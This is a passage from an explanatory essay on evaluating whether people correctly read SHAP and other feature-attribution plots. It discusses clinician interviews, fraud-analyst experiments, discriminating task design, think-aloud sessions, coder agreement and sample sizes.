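Habit could also lead people to misread the bars. Doctors usually compare a blood value with a normal range, and one nurse wanted the plot to include these ranges. SHAP bars instead show changes from a baseline risk. In the records behind this prototype, 95 of the 173 observations came from patients with decompensation. If the baseline was the average for those records, it was about 55 per cent, and a bar showing a decrease from there doesn't mean the value is healthy.

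Domain expertise did help the participants judge what to do with an explanation. When the counterfactuals suggested that a lower NT-proBNP or a higher haemoglobin would reduce the predicted risk, the internist objected that doctors can't influence NT-proBNP directly. A cardiologist warned that someone might order a transfusion to raise the haemoglobin, which would be the wrong treatment. Most of the credit card applicants in the earlier interviews would have no such knowledge. But expertise didn't always make the participants cautious. Another cardiologist said of the SHAP bars, "I'd factor this into medication dosing", which the bars can't justify.

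### Why a match is weak evidence

Suppose three cardiologists look at the long bar for NT-proBNP. One correctly reads its length as how far this value moved the prediction from the baseline. Another thinks it shows how abnormal the value is, and the third thinks it shows how much the risk would fall if treatment lowered the value. All three expected NT-proBNP to matter most, so all will say the plot matches their experience.

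In terms of probability, hearing "it matches" changes the odds that a reading is correct as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

If 90 per cent of correct readers and 90 per cent of mistaken readers would report a match, then a reader's report of a match doesn't change the odds that the reader is correct. The report would be informative only if mistaken readers were less likely to make it, and there is little reason to think they are when the plot puts the best-known warning sign on top.

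People can easily make sense of a scrambled plot. In the 2020 survey, one participant saw SHAP plots with the feature names rearranged, put together a story about a married, college-educated person with a full-time job, and decided that it "makes actual sense". People who know a subject well may find this especially easy, because they have more stories to draw on.

If a cardiologist reads the bars in an explanation plot correctly and they agree with medical knowledge, that agreement is some reason to think the model relies on sensible features. But it can't also prove that the cardiologist read the bars correctly, because the check assumes a correct reading.

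Haas and colleagues note that few participants asked in detail what SHAP values mean, and suggest that doctors may not need much technical instruction. That may be right for a doctor who only wants to see which blood value has the longest bar. But people also stay silent about things they don't understand. One data scientist in the 2020 sessions admitted not fully understanding SHAP values and added, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason."

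### Which differences researchers have measured

Collaris, Liang and Willemsen ran two experiments with 546 participants in total, the most in any of these studies. They compared bar plots, waterfall plots and force plots, which line up all the attributions along a single axis. Bars and waterfalls worked equally well, and force plots seemed to work worse. This ranking didn't depend on the participants' skills or experience, so the experiments don't support the idea that experts need a more elaborate chart. Experienced people may still read all three plots better than others do.

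The evidence that machine learning experience affects reading comes from an exploratory analysis in the 2020 survey, of people who all had some experience already. The 2024 experiment found no such difference. It linked hours spent with explanation tools to slightly fewer errors of one kind, but hours of use are a poor measure of knowledge of the method. The doctors and policy researchers showed that someone can use a method for a year without knowing how it works. The evidence that experts skim while novices study comes from only 23 sessions.

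The cardiovascular interviews collected 15 people's opinions of one patient's plots but did not measure whether domain expertise affected how people read them. Such interviews are fairly rare. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of explanations in cardiology, in which almost half did not evaluate the explanations and only 11 per cent used feedback from healthcare professionals. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with explanatory heatmaps but overruled fewer of the system's wrong answers. That experiment measured the radiologists' decisions, which could have improved even if they misread the heatmaps.

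## Why a right decision does not show a right reading

The heatmaps may have helped those radiologists simply by prompting them to look at the scan again.

A reading and the decision based on it can each be right or wrong, in any combination. Suppose the bank's rule is to run a risk assessment whenever the missing assessment has the longest bar, which is the case for the request with a score of 90.

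| | Right decision: run the assessment | Wrong decision: don't run it |
|---|---|---|
| Right reading | Sees that the missing assessment has the longest bar and follows the rule | Sees the same bar but thinks an assessment costs too much |
| Wrong reading | Takes the bar of 30 for a 30 per cent chance of collection and orders an assessment to be safe | Takes a bar to the right as a sign that the request is going well |

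Anyone who counts right decisions is adding up the first column, and the total doesn't reveal how many came from each row.

### How much a success rate can hide

Let *q* be the share of people who read the plot correctly, and assume for now that they always decide correctly. Let *c* be the chance that someone with a wrong reading still makes the right decision. The share of right decisions is then

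$$s = q + (1-q)\,c$$

Suppose 60 of 100 analysts read the plot correctly and all 60 make the right decision. Let *c* be the proportion of the other 40 who also decide correctly. If *c* is 0.5, 20 of them do, so the success rate is 80 per cent and a quarter of the right decisions rest on wrong readings. If *c* is 0.9, 36 of them do, so the success rate rises to 96 per cent and 37.5 per cent of the right decisions rest on wrong readings. The number of analysts who read the plot correctly is the same in both cases.

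Solving for *q* gives (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A success rate of 96 per cent could mean that 92 per cent of people read correctly (if *c* is 0.5), that 60 per cent did (if *c* is 0.9), or that nobody did (if *c* is 0.96).

Even when *c* is known, the estimate of *q* can be imprecise. With 100 people and a success rate of 96 per cent, the standard error of the success rate is about 2 percentage points. Estimating *q* means dividing that error by 1 − *c*, so when *c* is 0.9, the standard error for *q* is about 20 points. It would be about 5 points with the same 100 people if wrong readings never led to the right decision.

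The assumption about correct readers is also generous. Some of the process analysts with expertise in prediction understood the plots but declined to recommend anything. If correct readers make the expected decision only 70 per cent of the time and *c* is 0.9, the success rate with 60 correct readers out of 100 is 78 per cent. Teaching the other 40 to read the plot would lower the rate to 70 per cent.

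### Where the lucky decisions come from

People who misread a plot, or ignore it, can still reach the right decision using what they already know. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while they judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a biography described. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with an AI's prediction and an explanation. For half the cases, the explanation was a LIME feature attribution, shown as bars or highlighted words.

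One participant knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." When participants had a strong opinion that agreed with the AI, they decided quickly, sometimes without checking the explanation.

The table adds up the 208 decisions that participants made with feature attributions across the two tasks.

| AI's prediction | Participant's first answer | Decisions | Right with the explanation |
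|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 95 | 94% |
| Right | Wrong | 35 | 71% |
| Wrong | Right | 31 | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 47 | 6% |

In the first row, a participant could succeed by repeating an earlier answer or by copying the AI, but neither would work in the last row. Participants got only three of those 47 decisions right, each time because they disagreed with the weights in the explanation. Chen and colleagues didn't mark readings as right or wrong, so the table can't give a value for *q*. But it shows that a study made up mostly of cases like those in the first row would produce a high success rate whether or not anyone could read the explanation.

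Decision-makers can also reach the right decision by using the model's score. In the first of two experiments in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly flagged people as high earners. They judged each of ten people twice, first with only the person's details and the model's confidence score, and then with SHAP values as well. They were right 59 per cent of the time without the SHAP values and 61 per cent with them. A further test ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more.

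The students then discussed the cases in groups and wrote 22 reports on how one could have told the correct flags from the false ones. They mentioned the person's details most often, followed by the confidence score. When the SHAP values seemed sensible, they took them as support for the prediction, and when the values seemed odd, they mentally adjusted the confidence score. The groups wrote in hindsight, so their reports may not describe what people did during the task. Still, in the bank example, a score of 90 already suggests that someone should step in, so an analyst who looks no further will often be right.

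In the second experiment, 57 participants judged whether a model was right to flag pupils in a mathematics course. In five of 14 cases, the SHAP values seemed to affect the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who had SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with two of the 20 who did not have them. Weerts and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. People's reasons can therefore change without a measurable change in how often they are right.

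Other information on the screen can also help people make the right decision. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 crowd workers pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, with a bar chart for each model. Participants had to choose the model that would be more accurate in the real world. Some participants saw placebo bars made from random numbers.

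People with the placebo chose correctly 54.8 per cent of the time. They scored 49.5 per cent with one version of the data, about the same as guessing, and 60.2 per cent with a version that had eight extra features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants picked the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions warned against it. Doing so would have given the right answer in five of ten comparisons with the first version and six of ten with the second. Those rates are close to the actual scores, but nobody has tested whether participants chose this way.

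A placebo group, which saw random bars, gives a rough estimate of *c*, the chance that someone who misreads a plot still decides correctly. With the extra features, people who saw SHAP bars were right 69.5 per cent of the time. If *c* is 0.5, as for a coin toss, then *q*, the share of people who read the plot correctly, is 39 per cent. If *c* is 0.602, as in the placebo group, *q* is only 23 per cent. The second estimate assumes that people who misread real bars do as well as people who see random ones, which can't always be true. Participants who saw the coefficients of a ridge regression, a simple linear model, were right 46.7 per cent of the time with the same data. That is below the placebo group's score, so real explanations may have led some people away from the right answer.

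Every participant in that experiment had some kind of chart, so it can't show whether merely having an explanation affects decisions. The evidence on that is mixed. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which explanations with no relevant information produced about as much trust as real ones. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people given plausible but bogus explanations of whether a Eurovision song had won or lost tended towards their own intuitive choices. If an empty explanation does make people follow the AI, they will decide correctly whenever the AI is right.

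### Building a task that tells readings apart

A discriminating task is one on which correct and incorrect readings lead to different decisions. The four analysts who used only the last prefix still made the right decisions because their task was not discriminating.

Two over-time plots can do this if they end at the same point but differ before it. The figures below are for two invented bank requests. Both have a baseline of 40 and a score of 90 at every prefix length shown, so the two attributions always add up to 50.

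| Prefix length | Steady request: missing assessment | Steady request: balance | Erratic request: missing assessment | Erratic request: balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +29 | +21 | +30 | +20 |
| 4 | +31 | +19 | −10 | +60 |
| 5 | +30 | +20 | +35 | +15 |
| 6 | +29 | +21 | −5 | +55 |
| 7 | +30 | +20 | +30 | +20 |

The analyst can order an assessment now or wait for one more event. Waiting costs the analyst's team €10. If the team orders now and the missing assessment no longer raises the score after the next event, the team pays €200 for the assessment. Otherwise the bank pays.

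The answer key has a reading and a decision for each request:

| Request | Reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | The missing assessment has raised the score by about the same amount at every length | Order now |
| Erratic | The missing assessment has switched between raising and lowering the score at every step | Wait |

Someone who looks only at length seven sees identical values for the two requests, so they have no reason to treat them differently and will get one right and one wrong. The same is true of someone who relies on the score of 90, or on a general belief that assessments are a good idea. So only people who get both requests right should count as passing. Someone who tosses a coin for each request would have a one in four chance of passing a single pair, and a one in 64 chance of passing if the study used three pairs and required all of them.

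An unstable attribution doesn't by itself make any decision right or wrong, so the payment rule gives people a reason to care about stability, without telling them to look at the earlier values. If the instructions said "check whether the line is steady", the task would test whether people can use the history, but not whether they do so unprompted. Putting other cases between the two requests would also help keep people from noticing that they are a pair.

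An analyst could get a perfect score and still misread the plot. Someone who thinks the line shows the chance of collection, rather than a difference from a baseline, could still see which line jumps around. Detecting misreadings like this one requires separate tasks.

One could test for the belief that a negative bar means "more would help" by using the two loan applicants from the earlier example, one with no open accounts and one with three. Both have a negative bar, but only the first would gain from another account. Each applicant's plot comes with an ICE curve that shows this. The question is whether each applicant should open one more account, and anyone who goes by the bars alone will say yes to both.

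Before running such a study, it helps to work through each task and write down the decision that each misreading would lead to. If a misreading leads to the expected decision, the task can't detect it. This check only covers misreadings that someone has thought of in advance. Others tend to come out when people explain their reasons.

### Right answers and faulty reasoning afterwards

A wrong reason may do harm after the decision if people remember it. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what people remember after using an AI that gives right advice but wrong explanations. The 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six alone, then 12 with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. Afterwards they described each style in their own words.

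The explanations were short texts written by the language model GPT-4o. The incorrect ones mentioned features visible in the photograph but described the building as having the characteristics of a different style. The AI's classification was always right.

| Support (40 people each) | Right with support | Right afterwards, without it | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
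| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with an incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People with incorrect explanations still made the right decision 86 per cent of the time, far more often than people without support, but their descriptions of the styles were the worst of the four groups. Someone who looked only at the decisions would think the system was a success.

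The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. The descriptions by people who had received incorrect explanations differed significantly only from those by people who had received advice without explanations. The difference from the group with correct explanations was not significant after correction for multiple tests, nor was the difference from the group without support. Spitzer and colleagues had also predicted that people with incorrect explanations would do worse on the last six buildings, but the data did not support this. These people had improved by 11 points since the start, compared with 14 for the group with correct explanations.

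The study also differs from the case of a misread plot because the explanation was at fault, not the reader. In both cases, though, the person makes a right decision but has a false belief about why it is right.

Cabitza and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the wrong reasons did affect decisions. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly advised discarding the word "flowers" but said that the remaining words were colours, when they were all names of flowers. Students made more mistakes when correct advice came with a misleading explanation like this than when the explanation was sound, but they were not significantly less confident. The two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

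### The case for judging by outcomes

A company that wants to lose less money to fraud may not care what its analysts think a bar in an explanation plot means, as long as they stop the right payments. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that the way to evaluate an explanation is to have the people who do the job use it on real data, and to measure what the organisation is trying to achieve.

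The study involved an online merchant and three professional fraud analysts. A model scored each transaction from 0 to 1,000, and the analysts mostly reviewed those in the uncertain range of 500 to 617. The analysts could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the costs they assumed, this "regret" is

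$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8\,B + 3\,F}{4\,L}$$

where *B* is the value of the legitimate purchases that the analysts blocked, *F* the value of the fraudulent ones they approved, and *L* the value of all legitimate purchases. Blocking a genuine $100 purchase costs $80 on average, because the customer may not try again or may never return. Approving a fraudulent one costs $300.

The analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven set-ups. Two were placebos, one with randomly chosen features and the other with features unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

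| Information shown | Regret | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| Data, score and random explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

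The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but it hardly changed the regret, because the gain in accuracy came mainly from blocking fewer genuine purchases. They caught about the same share of fraud. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method, slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per decision, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone.

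In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, the explanations appeared to improve accuracy. Half of the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15 per cent in reality, and all mistakes counted equally. The difference between the two results is a good reason to measure what the merchant cares about. A test of reading could not have shown that the explanations wasted the analysts' time, and judging by the analysts' confidence would have led to the opposite conclusion.

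Three analysts is a very small sample, even if they were all the merchant had. They also saw SHAP first and the placebos last, and by then they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

The experiment also can't show why the explanations failed. The analysts may have misread the bars, or they may have read them correctly and learned nothing useful. Training might help in the first case but would be pointless in the second. Someone would have had to check the analysts' readings to find out which happened.

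### The case for checking reasons

People who misread a plot may not keep making good decisions, because *c* depends on the cases as well as on the people. Suppose 60 per cent of one team and 90 per cent of another read a plot correctly, and *c* is 0.9. Their success rates are 96 and 99 per cent, so a manager might reasonably treat the teams as equal. If the bank then starts handling a new kind of request for which *c* is 0.1, the rates fall to 64 and 91 per cent.

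Wrong readings can also hide errors in the model. For example, the bank's classifier might rely on a field that staff fill in only after deciding to send a request to collection. The classifier would appear very accurate on past cases, but the field is still blank when the bank needs a warning. An analyst who correctly reads the attributions for a few past cases might notice that this field always has the longest bar, while one who looks only at the score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

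People do not reliably find such errors even when they are given an explanation. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants who had been right on their own when the AI was wrong kept their answer only 13 times out of 31. Some of those who switched had checked only a few of the features and agreed with them.

A wrong reason is also useless as a justification. A loan officer may be right to reject the applicant with three open accounts, but mistakenly tell her that the negative bar means she needs more accounts. If she opens a fourth on that advice, she will lose another 10 points.

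Someone who cares only about outcomes could fairly answer much of this by testing people on better cases. The test could include new kinds of requests and known model errors, and could count harm to the loan applicant as an outcome. A discriminating task is itself a test of decisions. But nobody can build a test around a model error they haven't found yet, and catching such errors is one of the main reasons for showing people an explanation. The merchant's results are enough to justify removing the bars from the fraud analysts' screens, but even good results would not have shown that the analysts understood the bars.

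### What the AI Act requires

European law treats interpretation and decision as separate abilities. Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists what people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to do. Point (c), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods. Point (d) is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (b) is to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically.

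These duties do not apply yet. They start on the same dates as the Act's transparency requirement, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page lists as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment postponed the first date from August 2026.

Point (c) refers to the system's output and mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what can help. On a literal reading, an overseer who understands a score but misreads the bars beside it might therefore still meet the requirement. But a provider that relies on the bars to make the score understandable would have to show that people read them correctly. A record of well-judged overrides would be evidence for point (d), but the overseers could have produced it without understanding the bars at all.

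## Running think-aloud sessions and interviews

To find out whether overseers understand the bars, a provider has to hear them explain what the bars mean. In a think-aloud session, a person says what they are thinking while they do a task, and researchers record it. The sessions Rizzi and colleagues ran with eight process analysts are a good model, though some details need changing. Each session was held over Zoom and lasted 68 to 109 minutes. The analyst shared their screen while a facilitator guided them and an observer supported the facilitator.

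### Recruiting and setting up

Participants should be people who make the decision the plot is meant to support. Rizzi and colleagues chose experts in process management because they commonly decide how a process runs. Students are easier to recruit, but they can't draw on years of past cases when a plot confuses them, so they may make different mistakes from a credit officer.

Having two researchers is worth the extra effort. A facilitator who is listening closely will not also record exactly when the analyst hesitated or got help, so the observer should log those moments.

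Screen sharing shows which bar the analyst means by "this one". It also provides a partial check on what the analyst says. In the plots that Rizzi and colleagues used, the exact value of a point appeared when the analyst hovered over it. If an analyst claims to have compared the values at every prefix length but the cursor never left the last one, the facilitator has a reason to ask about it. (It isn't proof, since people can read a line without pointing at it.)

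The experimenter should ask participants to say their thoughts, not explain them. The instructions in *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, a study of people working with computer programs, include "If you are confused about something, say that." After 20 seconds of silence, the experimenter asks, "What are you thinking?" This question is useful because, unlike "Have you looked at the other bars?", it doesn't suggest that the person has missed something.

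### Checking the basics

The facilitator needs to know early whether the analyst can read the plot. In their warm-up, Rizzi and colleagues asked open questions, such as what the plots showed and which features most influenced the prediction. They also asked analysts how confident they were in their interpretation and what information they had missed.

Another option is to test participants before the task. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) prepared six clinicians to compare SHAP bar plots of predicted survival after treatment for prostate cancer. The clinicians watched a 10-minute video, then answered four true-or-false and six multiple-choice questions. Anyone who got a question wrong had to review a detailed explanation before starting the task.

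Some questions only checked that the clinicians understood the task, for instance that both plots on a slide were about the same patient. Others asked for the patient's age, the most important feature, or the features that increased the predicted survival. These are sensible basics, but the sample questions have no "cannot tell" option. A clinician could answer them all correctly and still believe that a bar shows how much survival would improve if the feature changed.

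Each clinician then reviewed 36 patients. For each patient, they saw plots from two models and chose the better prediction. One model had been trained so that, for example, a more advanced tumour never raised the predicted survival with everything else equal. Clinicians were more likely to choose this model when the two sets of SHAP values differed more. This suggests they got some information from the plots, but they may have relied on which features were listed rather than on what the bars measured.

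Which of the two ways to start a session is better depends on who will use the plot. If a hospital will train its staff, the entry test is appropriate, because the sessions should involve trained readers. If people will see the plot without preparation, correcting their mistakes at the start removes the errors the researchers want to find, so the open questions should come first and any corrections should wait until the end.

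The warm-up plot shouldn't teach anything false either. As mentioned earlier, naming all its features after events may have led one analyst to read the rows as a timeline.

### Asking for the reading, then the decision, then the reason

In each task, Rizzi and colleagues asked "How do you interpret the plot?" before asking what the analyst would do. This order matters because people who have already committed to a decision may describe the plot in a way that supports it. But an analyst who has just explained a plot to a stranger has probably studied it more carefully than they would at work. Researchers who want to know what people do unprompted can, in some tasks, let them think aloud until they decide and only then ask about the plot.

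The question about the decision should not steer analysts toward one option. Rizzi and colleagues began well by asking "what course of action would you suggest?", but their next question named the intervention they had in mind. It would be better to show every analyst the same written list of options, including doing nothing, before the first task.

The facilitator asks "Why?" last. If the answer mentions the plot, the facilitator can ask which part the analyst means. If the answer is vague, "Could you say more about that?" is a safe probe, unlike "Are you sure?", which most people take to mean that they are wrong.

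Rizzi and colleagues varied the order of the scenarios within each group. The analysts without expertise in prediction got through their second scenario much faster, whichever it was. If everyone had started with the hospital scenario, the bank scenario would have looked easier. Plot order can distort comparisons in the same way. With three plots, three of the six possible orders are enough to put each plot first, second and third equally often.

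The observer should log all help, however small. When BM1 struggled with the dataset plot, the facilitator explained what the average referred to, and BM1 replied, "Okay, and now I get it." BF2 asked what an average label value was, and the facilitator said, "Labels can be one or zero." Rizzi and colleagues report that analysts often needed explanations, but they don't count how many correct readings came before this help and how many after. A timed log would have made that count possible.

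### Coding a short transcript

In this invented example, an analyst looks at the single-prediction plot for the bank request. The plot has a bar of 30 for the missing risk assessment and a bar of 20 for the balance, but it doesn't show the baseline or the score. In the answer key, the right decision is to order an assessment.

| Line | What happens | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The facilitator asks how she interprets the plot. | Set question |
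| 2 | "The longest bar is the one for no risk assessment. That's 30." | Correct reading: largest attribution |
| 3 | "So there's a 30 per cent chance it goes to collection." | Wrong reading: bar as probability |
| 4 | The facilitator asks her to say more about the 30. | Neutral probe |
| 5 | "Out of a hundred like this, thirty end up there." | Wrong reading: bar as probability |
| 6 | The facilitator asks what she would do. | Set question |
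| 7 | "Order the assessment." | Right decision |
| 8 | The facilitator asks why. | Set question |
| 9 | "Thirty per cent is a lot to risk when a check is so cheap." | Reason: relies on line 3 |
| 10 | "And I can't change the balance anyway." | Reason: knowledge of the work |
| 11 | "Is it a percentage, though? It doesn't say." | Doubt about the units |
| 12 | The facilitator explains that each bar shows how far a feature moved the score from the average. | Help: baseline |
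| 13 | "Then the missing check accounts for 30 points of the difference." | Correct reading, after help |

The codes show that her right decision rests on a wrong reading, and they show which wrong reading it was.

Line 3 on its own could be loose talk, because someone who says "30 per cent" might mean 30 points of score. The probe in line 4 is important because it leads to line 5, which makes that interpretation hard to defend.

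Lines 2 and 3 show why one code for each plot isn't enough. The analyst found the longest bar but misunderstood what it measured, so a single code of "correct" or "wrong" would miss either her correct reading or her mistake. It is better to code each item in the answer key separately.

The facilitator made a mistake in line 12. Asking "What do you take it to be?" would have kept the question open, and the explanation could have waited until the end. The log records the help, so readers at least can't mistake line 13 for a reading the analyst reached alone.

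She also gave two reasons, and the transcript doesn't show which mattered more. At the end of the task, the facilitator could ask what would have changed her decision. If she answers "if it had been five per cent", she was probably acting on her misreading.

Rizzi and colleagues also coded readings, decisions and reasons separately. They coded all eight analysts' responses to one plot before moving on to the next, which makes it easier to apply the same standard to everyone. In a second round, they added codes for topics that came up in the interviews, such as confidence and what-if analysis. Researchers can add a code for a misreading nobody expected, but they shouldn't change the answer key to fit it.

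It also helps if the person coding the readings doesn't know what the analyst decided. A coder who knows that the decision was right may code an unclear remark as a correct reading.

### Whether to believe what people say

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended think-aloud reports by distinguishing between kinds of speech. People can say the words already in their heads, or put into words something else they are attending to, such as the length of a bar. Ericsson and Simon argued that neither changes the sequence of thoughts, though the second may slow it down. Explaining does change the sequence, because giving reasons requires people to search their memory or work something out, which brings in thoughts they would not otherwise have had.

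Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know what caused their behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. None mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. People in this situation seem to offer a plausible theory of why someone would make such a choice, and they may sincerely believe it.

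The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different questions. The analyst is in a good position to answer "What does this bar tell you?", since the question is about what she believes. Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply to "Why did you order the assessment?", which is about what caused her decision. The reason in line 9 may have occurred to her only when the facilitator asked.

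A stated reason still matters when someone has to justify the decision, even if it didn't cause the decision. But anyone who wants to know whether the plot caused the decision should change the plot and see whether the decision changes, as in the discriminating tasks described earlier.

Fox, Ericsson and Best, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 comparisons of people who spoke while doing a task with people who worked silently. The studies had almost 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), even after allowing for whether the task was mainly visual. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved their performance. All the methods tended to slow people down.

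Ericsson was testing his own theory here, but a later experiment by other researchers gives broadly similar results. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked 640 people to think aloud while solving arithmetic puzzles, and compared them with 60 who were not asked to. On the same puzzles, the people thinking aloud found the solution 49 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the others (p = 0.067), and took an average of 125.1 seconds, compared with 117.7 (p = 0.008). Both groups found the same puzzles hard, which suggests that speaking did not change how people approached them.

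That doesn't prove that speaking is harmless. The comparison group had only 60 people, and a rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true loss could be as large as 8 percentage points. In other experiments, speaking made people worse at recognising faces and at solving puzzles that depend on a sudden insight. None of these studies involved reading explanation plots.

The effect of explaining is the bigger concern in these sessions. The facilitator keeps asking people what the plot means and why they made their decision, and such questions tend to improve performance, so the error rates are more likely to be too low than too high. One way to check is to give the same decision tasks to a second group who work in silence.

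People also leave things out. Wurgaft and colleagues used software that checked every 20 seconds whether participants were talking and prompted those who weren't. They still had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. An analyst who never mentions the baseline may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it so well that it didn't seem worth mentioning, so the facilitator has to ask about it.

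### Agreement between coders

Two people who code the same transcript will sometimes disagree, and they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of statements on which the coders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance.

Suppose two coders mark 200 statements as correct or wrong readings. They agree on 170 of them, or 85 per cent, and each marks half of the statements as correct. If they marked at random, they would both say "correct" for a quarter of the statements and both say "wrong" for another quarter, so they would agree on 50 per cent. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which means the coders achieved 70 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

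The same 85 per cent agreement is much less impressive if each coder marks 90 per cent of the statements as correct, because they would then agree 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa would be only 0.17. This is likely when most readings are correct and the researchers are looking for a few wrong ones, so a report should give kappa and the number of statements in each category as well as the percentage.

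Rizzi and colleagues have no kappa to report because three of them coded the interviews together. Kappa needs at least two independent sets of codes, and joint coding produces only one. Coding together can catch things that one person would miss, but a confident colleague can also persuade the rest, and readers can't tell whether another team would have coded the interviews the same way. This matters for disputed cases, such as whether calling a line at zero "stable" is a misreading.

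Researchers can code separately, calculate kappa, and only then meet to settle their disagreements. If they calculate it after the meeting, it will be close to 1 however much they disagreed at first. Even when calculated before the meeting, a high kappa doesn't show that the codes are right, because both coders may be using the same faulty answer key.

A language model can do some of the coding when there are many transcripts. Two of the researchers on the puzzle study took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 recordings. At that rate, all 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in under two hours for $74. Its codes, and those of the six other models that Wurgaft and colleagues tested, matched the two researchers' codes less closely than the researchers' codes matched each other.

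Newer models may do better, but steps in an arithmetic puzzle are easier to identify than a misunderstanding of a baseline. A team should compare the model's codes with its own on a sample of transcripts before relying on the model. Eight sessions produce at most about 15 hours of recordings, which people can code without a model.

### What eight sessions can show

A few sessions are good for discovering errors. If a share *p* of readers make an error, the chance that at least one of *n* participants makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 25 per cent of readers make the error, the chance with eight participants is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 per cent.

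| Readers who make the error | Chance of seeing it in 8 sessions | Sessions for about a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 4 |
| 25% | 90% | 8 |
| 10% | 57% | 22 |
| 5% | 34% | 45 |

These figures assume that everyone who would make the error does so in the session and that the researchers notice it. If they notice only half the time, the chance of finding an error that 25 per cent of people make falls from 90 to 66 per cent. This is another reason to use tasks that bring errors out.

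Eight sessions are much less useful for estimating how common an error is. Four of the eight process analysts used only the last prefix, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all analysts who would do so runs from about 16 to 84 per cent, so the sessions can't show whether most analysts make this error. If the true share were 16 per cent, four or more analysts out of eight would make the error only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 84 per cent, four or fewer would make it equally rarely.

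Even this interval is too optimistic, because its calculation assumes that the eight analysts were a random sample. Rizzi and colleagues selected the analysts, and say that the findings do not generalise beyond the study.

An error that no participant makes in the sessions may still be fairly common among readers. If 31 per cent of readers make it, there is a 5 per cent chance that none of eight participants will.

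Comparing groups within such a study is even harder. Two of the four analysts with expertise in prediction used only the last prefix, and so did two of the four without it. The interval for each group runs from 7 to 93 per cent, so the equal counts provide almost no evidence about whether expertise makes a difference.

### Turning observed errors into survey questions

To estimate how common an error is to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 96 participants. For 5 points, they need about 385. Running that many 90-minute interviews is impractical, so a survey makes more sense at this stage.

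The sessions supply wrong answers to use as choices in the survey. A survey writer who hasn't heard anyone read the plot has to guess what people might get wrong, and those guesses may not tempt anyone. A wrong answer that an analyst gave confidently is more likely to attract others who think the same way. The questions below use the bank request, and the last one is an ordinary check.

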